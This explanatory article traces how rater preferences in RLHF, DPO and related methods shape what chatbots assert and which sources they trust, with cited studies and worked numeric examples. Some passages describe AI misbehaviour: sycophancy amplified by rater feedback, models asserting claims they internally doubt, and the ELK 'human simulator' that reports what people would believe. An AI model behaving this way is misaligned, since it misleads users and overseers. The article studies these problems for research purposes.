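# How rater feedback shapes what language models treat as true and which sources they trust

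## How rater judgements become part of a model

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT from these models in stages. They first train a *base model* only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. All later training is called *post-training*, and much of it relies on judgements about which answers are better than others. A *rater*, who supplies these judgements, may be a paid contractor, an expert, an ordinary user or another AI system. In the best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers raters will prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that this model scores highly.

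Truth is only one of the many things raters weigh when they compare answers. So the people who rated earlier answers partly shape what a chatbot states as fact and which sources it trusts. Their influence could make a model more accurate, but it could also replace the slant of its training text with their own.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a certain supplement improves sleep. One candidate answer says that trials found little effect and cites a national health agency. The other says that most people fall asleep faster with it and cites a popular wellness site. A contractor reads both and picks the first.

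### From the base model to the finished chatbot

The base model trained on pages of both kinds and can continue a text either way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* why developers train it further. They may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers. On this account, post-training mostly selects among things the base model could already write.

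*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers. OpenAI then trained the base model to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*.

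Next, the model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Records of these comparisons are called *preference data*. In the supplement case, the record contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the contractor's reasons. She may have looked up the trials or relied on the agency's name. Ouyang and colleagues did ask contractors to mark separately whether an answer contained a hallucination (made-up information), but the reward model learned from the rankings alone. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the alternatives shown. A model could therefore learn from the supplement pair even if both answers were wrong.

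A *reward model* then extends the comparisons to answers that no person has seen. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Developers adjust it until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. A wider gap between two answers means a more confident prediction of which one raters would choose. The contractor's verdict is only one of those collected on some 33,000 prompts, and others conflict with it. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward model therefore learns patterns that hold across many verdicts. If contractors usually prefer the answer with the agency citation, on diets and skin creams as well as on sleep, the reward model will probably score agency citations highly in general, even on topics where raters compared no answers.

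In the last step, the chatbot answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer in place of a human rater, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's dataset for this step contained 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the version it started from because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones it was trained on. The penalty also keeps the answers varied. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved chatbot's answers and repeat the process.

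Some methods do without the reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot itself on what Lambert calls "literally the same data". For each pair, training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The contractor's choice therefore directly makes the chatbot more likely to give the agency answer and less likely to give the wellness answer.

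In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) also removed the need for pairs of answers. Their method needs only approval or disapproval of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up for the agency answer from someone who never saw the other one. It matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A single rating is harder to interpret, though. When a rater chooses between two answers, anything the answers share can be ruled out as the reason for the choice, but a single rating gives no comparison for ruling anything out.

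DPO can also teach a model to use a source's name as a shortcut for judging quality. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that search the web and choose products, hotels or scholarly papers for a user. When one source more often supplied the better item in the DPO training pairs, the agents learned to prefer that source, and balancing the pairs could reduce an existing preference. A set of health comparisons in which agency answers nearly always win would have the same imbalance, though the size of the effect there is unknown.

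Commercial developers also combine several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning considers whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, among other things, and the weight given to each signal shapes the result. When an answer can be checked, as in mathematics, developers can reward correctness without consulting a rater. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such training from standard RLHF for this reason. The supplement question has no such answer key, so training on it depends more on the raters.

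### Raters and the questions they answer

Contractors rate answers according to a developer's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. An expert rater such as a sleep physician might know the relevant trials first-hand and notice that an answer citing an agency misreports them.

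Users have a stake in the answers they rate, so someone who already takes the supplement may well give the wellness answer a thumbs-up. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training newly included, among other changes, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The model became markedly more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user appears to believe even when it is wrong, and OpenAI began to roll the update back within days. The company judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

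AI systems now do a growing share of the rating. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes pipelines in which a stronger model generates the preference signals, to avoid the bottleneck of human labour. An AI rater has usually gone through post-training itself, so it may pass on the tastes of earlier raters. Outsiders can seldom trace this. Lambert reports that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. That makes it hard to link a chatbot's habit to a particular *rater pool*, the group of people or systems whose judgements developers combine into one training signal.

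The wording of the question affects a judgement as much as the choice of rater. A rater asked "Which answer is better?" may weigh accuracy, clarity, tone and usefulness together, and has to pick a winner even when both answers are false. A rater asked "Is this claim correct?" should check the claim against evidence, and can judge both answers wrong. "Is this source reliable?" is about the agency or the wellness site in general, so a rater could respond without reading either answer. The contractor could think, without contradiction, that the agency answer is better written, that its claim about the supplement is mistaken and that the agency is reliable on the whole. A developer who records only the preference cannot recover the other two opinions.

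### What "the model treats it as true" can mean

Suppose someone reports that, after training on many choices like the contractor's, the chatbot treats the agency's view of the supplement as true. This claim could mean four different things, and researchers measure each differently.

What a model treats as true may mean what it asserts, which researchers measure by checking its statements independently. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. They also counted invented details in tasks such as summarising, where the output should use only information from the supplied text. They called what they measured truthfulness rather than honesty, because measuring honesty would require comparing the output with the model's "belief", which they could not infer.

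A model's confidence in a claim is separate from the claim itself. Two chatbots can both write that the supplement has little effect, while one gives the claim a probability of 60% and the other 99%. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual queries. The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, post-training raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.018 to 0.262. A gap of that size would mean, for instance, that claims held at 90% confidence are right about 64% of the time. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so raters may not be responsible for the entire increase. They are a plausible part of the cause, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in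 Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

The chatbot may also have come to favour the agency as a source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, measured such preferences in twelve models. They showed each model two news stories with the same meaning under the names of different outlets, controlled for order, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Because the content was equivalent, a consistent preference for one outlet had to come from its name. Direct questions about preferences gave different results. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between items. Song and colleagues compared the effects of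 source name and quality by looking at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one. At the median, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. When the sources were swapped, it selected the worse item 2% of the time. Selecting a source doesn't mean accepting its claims, since a chatbot can link to the wellness site and contradict it in the next sentence.

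Finally, the report may concern the model's internal activity. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fed models simple true and false statements, such as which country a city lies in, and took the difference between the average internal activity for each group. That difference gives a direction that serves as a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects whether a model represents a statement as true. The direction was highly similar before and after post-training. The models tested included Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration deteriorated sharply in *The Alignment Paradox*. The similarity shows that a model encodes truth in much the same way as before, but not whether a particular contested claim, such as one about a supplement, has moved from the false side to the true side.

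What a model asserts can also differ from what it believes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF substantially increased how often models explicitly asserted claims, especially when their measured internal belief in the claim was low. A chatbot could therefore begin to recommend the supplement without its internal beliefs about the supplement becoming more favourable.

### Accuracy, credibility and bias substitution

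*Factual accuracy* is a claim's agreement with the best available check that does not depend on the raters, which for the supplement could be a careful review of well-run trials. *Source credibility* is how far people or models treat a source's word as a reason to believe a claim. The two can differ, since the agency may lag behind the newest trials while the wellness site happens to be right, and a chatbot may credit the agency with a statement it never made. In the contractor's pair, the claim and the source changed together, so we cannot tell from her choice which of them she rewarded. To find out, researchers would need to present both the accurate and the inaccurate claim sometimes under the agency's name and sometimes under the wellness site's.

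*Bias substitution* is the replacement of one systematic slant in a model by the slant of its raters or of the labels it trained on. An experiment can refute a claim that this has happened. For example, a base model might overrate supplements because its training text is full of enthusiastic pages, while its raters distrust all supplements. Researchers would measure the model's and the raters' errors on the same questions against the trial evidence, then train the model on the ratings. If substitution occurs, the old error should fade and the model should begin to dismiss even the supplements that work. A second copy, trained on the same prompts and answers but with ratings from a sceptical, well-informed pool, should not pick up that new error. If both copies simply move closer to the evidence, the raters have corrected the model. If a pool of enthusiasts makes the original overrating worse,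 they have amplified an existing bias, which is a different failure from substitution.

InstructGPT gives a first hint of how much the choice of raters matters. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's preferences. They were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in training. The small gap suggests that no group's particular preferences had much effect on the models. But the same company had selected all the contractors with the same screening test, and the comparison would not have revealed a bias they shared.

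## What raters are told about truth and sources

InstructGPT's raters shared an employer, a screening test and a set of instructions from OpenAI. Instructions can give every rater in a pool the same habit, such as trusting encyclopaedias. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow, three research systems from 2021 and 2022, came with unusually detailed accounts of what their raters had to do. All three searched the web and showed raters the evidence behind an answer.

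### Asking about support instead of truth

Checking a factual claim from scratch is slow, and raters may disagree about where to look. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made the task easier by training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to search the web, copy out passages and cite them in its answers. Raters then judged whether an answer's claims were "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed them or that they were common knowledge. Raters did not have to do any research of their own.

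Raters still had to decide which references were reliable. Under the full procedure, a rater scored the trustworthiness of each of two answers' references, then marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. She then compared the answers on several points, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information, and gave an overall verdict. OpenAI asked her to weigh unsupported information most heavily in that verdict, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. In the supplement example, the contractor would have rated the wellness site, its claim about sleep and the whole answer separately.

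OpenAI trained the reward model only on raters' overall verdicts, and for most of the project it made all the other rating steps optional in 90% of comparisons. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. A rater's opinion of a source could therefore influence WebGPT only by changing which answer the rater preferred. Nakano and colleagues call rating sources a difficult judgement call on which they did not expect universal agreement, and they thought WebGPT had learned little of the nuance. When OpenAI announced the system, it listed "What makes a source reliable?" among the questions its approach raised.

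DeepMind asked raters narrower questions. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite to answer a question and back the answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Raters saw two such answers and could tick two boxes for each, *plausible* and *supported*. An answer was plausible if it was "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". The definition of supported was stricter: "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." An answer failed this test if the rater needed more information to be convinced or knew it was false. When only one answer earned both ticks, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose an answer because it was more helpful, gave them less to read or used more natural English.

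DeepMind also told raters how far to trust the source. It warned them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might be deliberate lies, but told them to "assume that Wikipedia is always correct" and not to look anything up. They saw a page's title and the quoted passage but not its web address. In a separate test in the same project, which compared the model's answers with answers from Reddit, raters could consider how reliable a linked page was likely to be, judging by its address or title.

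In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked raters similar questions about conversations with Sparrow, a chatbot. Raters first said whether the AI should search the internet for its next reply. They then saw four candidate replies, two of them with a short extract from a web page. A reply was plausible if it was "reasonable, on topic, could be true", and supported if its evidence convinced the rater that it was correct. For each reply without evidence, DeepMind asked whether quoting facts from the internet could support it.

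In a separate task, Sparrow's raters also tested the chatbot against written rules. Each rater received one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it and reported whether it had. Some of the 23 rules dealt with false statements that raters might otherwise let pass, such as a chatbot's claim to have a body. DeepMind trained one reward model on these reports and another on the raters' choices between replies. Unlike OpenAI with WebGPT, DeepMind also trained the preference models for GopherCite and Sparrow to predict whether raters would find an answer supported and plausible.

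### The raters and their verdicts

WebGPT's data came from 56 contractors. Ten came through the freelance site Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and a comparison took them about ten minutes. Five people supplied roughly half of the data, so their ideas of a trustworthy source had a large influence on it. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed at a similar rate, although WebGPT's procedure was far more elaborate.

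DeepMind recruited GopherCite's raters on a crowdsourcing platform, accepting only people in the United Kingdom who spoke English as a first language and had a degree. It then screened them for agreement with the researchers. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already rated, and 24 of them reached the required 85% agreement. The pool eventually grew to 113 people, who supplied all the training data, including more than 33,000 rated pairs for the reward model. This kind of screening removes careless raters along with careful ones who disagree with the researchers about what counts as convincing evidence, and nobody can tell afterwards how many careful raters were excluded.

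Sparrow's raters were paid participants who completed a tutorial and comprehension checks. Glaese and colleagues report that these raters still often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supported a statement. Showing raters evidence saves them from searching for it, but they have to understand it. For example, an extract of around 500 characters from a paper on the sleep supplement could include a positive result and omit that the trial had no control group.

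All three systems did well by their raters' standards. Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to answers people wrote using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI removed the citations, hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions. These contractors were asked directly which answer was more accurate and were told to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine, so they had to judge whether claims were true, not just whether a source supported them.

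Raters judged GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of short factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that called for an explanation. On the factual set, answers and passages selected by human annotators scored 83.5%. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, its results rose above 90% on the factual set and above 80% on the explanatory one. The comparable figure for Sparrow's answers with evidence was 78%. These percentages count answers that raters found convincing, so they measure accuracy only as far as the raters and the quoted pages were right.

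### How a supported answer can be false

Menick and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to test whether answers that raters found plausible and supported were also true. In the usual rating task, raters judged 59.3% of the answers from one version of GopherCite plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters compared the answers, without their quotes, to a list of trusted correct answers and judged only 22.4% truthful. Learning to provide evidence had not made the model more truthful on these questions. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotes, scored 31.0%, although it also gave noncommittal answers more often. When answers had to be informative as well as truthful, GopherCite scored 22.2% and Gopher 21.2%.

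When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the drink's advertising slogan. Raters marked the answer both plausible and supported, because it is a natural reply in conversation and the quote contains it. The answer is false, and the raters' comments suggest they knew this. DeepMind's definition of "supported" mentioned truth, but the training data had not covered slogans, satire or fiction, and raters settled on a looser reading of the definition.

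Menick and colleagues also identified a deeper problem with the format. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that has to quote something will struggle to support the true answer but can easily find a quote for the false one. The model did much better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because it could quote articles debunking the ten-per-cent myth. The requirement to quote therefore favours claims that somebody has written down, whether or not they are true.

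The same thing can happen with a serious claim, such as the one about the supplement. Suppose the chatbot accurately quotes a respectable medical journal's report of a small trial in which people who took the supplement fell asleep faster. The answer matches the quote, but a rater who isn't allowed to look anything up cannot learn that several larger trials found no effect. Menick and colleagues give a similar warning about citing a study that others could not replicate. A more trustworthy source would not solve this, because the problem is which evidence the chatbot selected.

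Nakano and colleagues say that their training procedure rewards references that raters will find convincing, even when these do not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. To investigate, they chose 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. Affirming questions, such as one asking why the government faked the moon landing, tended to get inaccurate answers more often. The researchers treated this result as suggestive because they had only 60 questions. OpenAI concluded in its announcement that citing sources would eventually not be enough to evaluate accuracy, since a capable enough model would cherry-pick them.

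WebGPT nevertheless did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, ahead of every version of GPT-3 that the researchers tested. They believe this is because training pushed WebGPT towards reliable sources, partly through filtering by Microsoft's Bing search engine and partly through the instructions to raters. That explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI would have needed to compare WebGPT with a model whose raters had no instructions about trustworthiness. WebGPT's lead over GopherCite is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the systems had different base models and the two companies judged the answers separately. WebGPT still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and one answer included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

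Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would have prevented such errors, since even Wikipedia contains errors and bias and no list could cover every claim of interest. They would rather help raters judge answers, for example through *debate*, in which a second model looks for evidence against the answer. In the supplement case, that model could produce the larger trials. They are less hopeful about contentious claims, where a model may present one view, or the majority's view, as settled fact. In a related problem, Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical or financial advice that its rules forbade, and even stereotypes, because DeepMind had not blocked forums.

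### Rules for more recent chatbots

Some instructions give truth less prominence. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) asked raters to mark on an eight-point scale which of two chatbot answers was more helpful, and defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". That definition does not mention accuracy or sources, so a rater could follow it without checking either.

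OpenAI took a more public approach in 2024 with the first draft of its *Model Spec*, a set of rules for how its models should behave. The company intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines when creating RLHF data. It had not yet used the *Model Spec* in that form, although it had based parts of the document on its existing RLHF documentation. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the rules directly.

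By its October 2025 edition, the main body of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consisted of direct instructions to the model. A "chain of command" sets out which instructions take priority when they conflict, and separate commentary explains the rules. The document is therefore a better guide to the behaviour OpenAI wants than to what its raters do. A rater applying a rule that the model should be accurate still needs to know whether she may search the web, how much evidence is enough and what to do when two reputable sources disagree. An AI rater would face the same questions and might answer them differently.

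Developers also face pressure from the US government as a customer. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality, and the White House budget office issued guidance on it that December. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to review what it tells raters about facts and contested questions. The two standards can conflict. If the evidence on a politically disputed question clearly favours one side, a rater who rewards balance may mark down the more accurate answer.

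### The contractors' own rules

A developer's rules often reach raters through another company. In his textbook, Lambert describes how a developer buys preference data from a vendor that manages the workforce. The two agree on intricate instructions covering priorities and corner cases, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. A smaller contract may cost around $500,000. The default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the material openly, which helps explain why so few of these instructions become public. OpenAI did release its instructions for InstructGPT, and they remain a popular example.

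In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a leaked internal spreadsheet from Surge AI, which had supplied most of WebGPT's contractors. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, it listed the websites gig workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune models for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. Workers could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but not *The New York Times* or Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counted more than 120 permitted sites, including the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health, and more than 50 barred ones.

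Surge AI may have barred some sites in the spreadsheet for reasons other than credibility. Bloomberg and *The New York Times* are both major news organisations, so a difference in reliability does not obviously explain why the spreadsheet treats them differently. Surge AI may have wanted to avoid publishers likely to raise copyright objections to the use of their articles. Companies also exclude sites for technical reasons. OpenAI removed Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora from WebGPT's search results to stop the model copying answers from them, regardless of whether those answers were true.

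Whatever the reason for the list, it could affect which sources a chatbot favours. Tom's Guide reports that workers could use the permitted sites when they wrote prompts and answers. If good answers in the training data regularly cite the Mayo Clinic and never cite *The New York Times*, a model may learn to favour the Mayo Clinic's name, as Song and colleagues' agents did in a similar situation. It is unknown whether this happened to Claude. The reports do not establish how strictly workers followed the list, how much of their work Anthropic used or whether raters also applied the list when they compared answers.

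Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it without Anthropic's involvement. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer can publish its own rules in full and still not know every rule its raters follow. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders cannot check who the raters are, whether they have expertise in the subjects they judge, which sources they may consult, or whether the developer keeps their opinion of a claim separate from their preference for an answer.

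## What a reward model can learn about truth, in theory

A developer that knew everything about its raters would still need to know how training uses their verdicts. Two formulas describe this for an ideal case, and neither has a term for whether an answer is true. The ideal case assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that runs to completion.

### From verdicts to scores to answers

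Reward models usually rest on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a question x and two answers a and b, it gives the chance that a rater prefers a:

P(a over b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)))

Here r(x, a) is the *reward*, the number the reward model gives to answer a to question x, and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

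During training, the developer knows how often raters preferred a to b and adjusts the rewards until this formula reproduces that frequency. If raters chose a 60% of the time, a's reward ends up higher than b's by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, where ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp.

A second formula gives the chatbot that results from training on those rewards:

tuned(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

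Here base(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x before this stage of training, and tuned(y | x) is the probability afterwards. The base model is whichever model enters the stage, often one already trained with supervised fine-tuning. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, so differences in reward count for more when β is small. Z(x) is the sum of base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the base model would never give stays at zero probability, however much raters would have liked it. DPO has the same ideal result.

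### An example with two groups of raters

The groups and numbers in this example are invented. Raters compare two answers to the supplement question, one citing source X and the other citing source Y. Group 1 prefers the answer citing X in 80% of comparisons, and group 2 in 30%. If group 1 supplies 60% of the judgements, raters as a whole prefer that answer in 60% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6), which gives the reward gap of 0.405.

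Suppose the starting model cites X and Y equally often. With β = 1, the tuned model picks X 60% of the time, just as the pool did. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the gap by ten, so the odds of picking X become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The model then picks X about 98% of the time, although even group 1 preferred it only 80% of the time.

| Share of group 1 / group 2 in the pool | Raters prefer X | Reward gap | Model picks X, β = 1 | Model picks X, β = 0.1 |
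|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |
| 50 / 50 | 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% |
| 40 / 60 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 / 70 | 45% | −0.201 | 45% | 12% |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the developer changes only the proportions in which it hires the two groups. Each rater's opinions stay the same, but the pool's preference moves by 15 percentage points and the β = 0.1 model's by 86. A user of that model could easily mistake a 60% majority for a near-consensus.

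The result also depends on how often the starting model cited X. If it had done so in only 1% of its answers, the 60/40 pool with β = 0.1 would have raised that to about 37%.

### Where truth enters

The example works out the same whether X or Y is the more accurate source. Truth affects the reward only through raters' choices, so raters have to be able to detect it. Suppose two answers about the supplement read equally well and cite the same agency, but one gives the wrong dose. If no rater can tell, raters choose each answer half the time and the reward gap is zero. Tuning then leaves the ratio of wrong-dose to right-dose answers the same as in the starting model. If raters find the wrong dose more plausible, training makes the model give it more often.

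A real reward model also has to score answers that no rater has compared. Raters can check many answers easily, and a reward model might learn from those cases to favour accuracy, even on questions that raters cannot check.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this may not happen. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could have tampered with the cameras, so people want to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. They train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions about the scene, using examples simple enough for people to label confidently.

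Two different reporters could do well on those examples. The *direct translator* reports what the system's internal picture of the scene implies. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. If the people labelling the examples make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers, so training on those examples cannot select one over the other. Their answers differ later, when a thief fools the camera so well that a person would be fooled too.

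If the labels contain systematic errors, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the errors. The same is true of reward models. Suppose raters choose the true answer 80% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on questions about a popular misconception. A reward model that always scored the true answer higher would predict that raters choose it more than half the time even on the misconceptions, and training would correct that prediction. A model of what raters believe can match both figures. The data therefore cannot distinguish a model of truth from a model of rater belief on questions raters get right, but the model of rater belief fits better on questions they consistently get wrong.

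Christiano and colleagues focus mostly on the case without errors, because they see more promising ways to deal with bad labels than to make training prefer the direct translator. One danger is that simulating a person could be simpler than translating the system's knowledge, and training may favour simple solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that gets this reward without being more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a scenario that fits what a person would see.

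Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they needed to show only that a human simulator could emerge. They did not estimate how likely that is, and they were optimistic about finding a solution.

### When raters favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the two formulas to questions that reveal a user's mistaken belief. They label each possible answer A = 1 if it endorses the belief and A = 0 if it does not. Their main result, converted to the β used here (theirs is the inverse), is:

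change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The left side is the tuned model's probability of endorsing the belief minus the starting model's. Cov is the *covariance*, a measure of how two quantities vary together, taken here over the answers the starting model would write. When agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than corrections, the covariance is positive and training increases sycophancy.

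The formula applies to any feature of an answer, including the source it cites. In the invented 60/40 pool with β = 1, if Y's reward is set to zero, the covariance is 0.125 and Z is 1.25. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.10, the rise from 50% to 60%.

When training changes the model only slightly, the condition reduces to what Shapira and colleagues call the *mean reward gap*. Sycophancy increases if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger optimisation this test can fail, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh a lower average.

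The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model almost always corrects the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify, so firm and accurate initial knowledge gives some protection. That protection weakens as β shrinks, as the invented rise from 1% to 37% illustrates.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the mean reward gap is positive precisely when this average is. The average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose ten equally likely agreeing answers each face the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. The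 nine contribute 0.405 each and the tenth −4.595, so the average is slightly negative and the correction gets a higher reward than the agreeing answers do on average.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions are an important cause, this preference should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. That would apply to thumbs-up data from chatbot users, who nearly always rate replies to their own questions.

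They also tested how common the gap is. They took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting answers generally scored higher on the rest.

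The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. The researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely where correction did. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30–40% figure is a less certain estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers instructed a model to produce equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers.

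They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop the model from agreeing more often than it did before training, and they prove that it changes the tuned model as little as possible. In the invented example, if we treat the answer citing X as the agreeing one, the penalty is 0.405 and the model returns to 50%. They did not test this minimal version in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

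To apply the correction, the developer needs a detector that can recognise agreement even when an answer only implies it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer also has to know which user beliefs are false, which is easy for a question with an answer key but hard for the supplement, where the evidence is in dispute.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Sycophancy involves a bias in one direction, but raters also differ from one another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their average chance of beating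 the other answers, known in voting theory as the *Borda count*.

This can put the wrong answer on top even when most raters are right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are three answers about the supplement:

- *Accurate*: large trials found little effect.
- *Hedged*: it seems to help many people, though results vary.
- *Miracle*: it cures insomnia.

Well-informed raters make up 60% of the pool. They rank the accurate answer first, the hedged answer second and the miracle answer last. The other 40% are enthusiasts, who rank the hedged answer first, the miracle answer second and the accurate answer last.

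| Answer | Against accurate | Against hedged | Against miracle | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Miracle | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The accurate answer beats both others head to head, but the hedged answer has the highest Borda count because every rater prefers it to the miracle cure. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these comparisons gives the hedged answer a reward about 0.305 higher than the accurate one. If the starting model writes all three answers equally often, the model tuned with β = 0.1 writes the hedged answer about 95% of the time.

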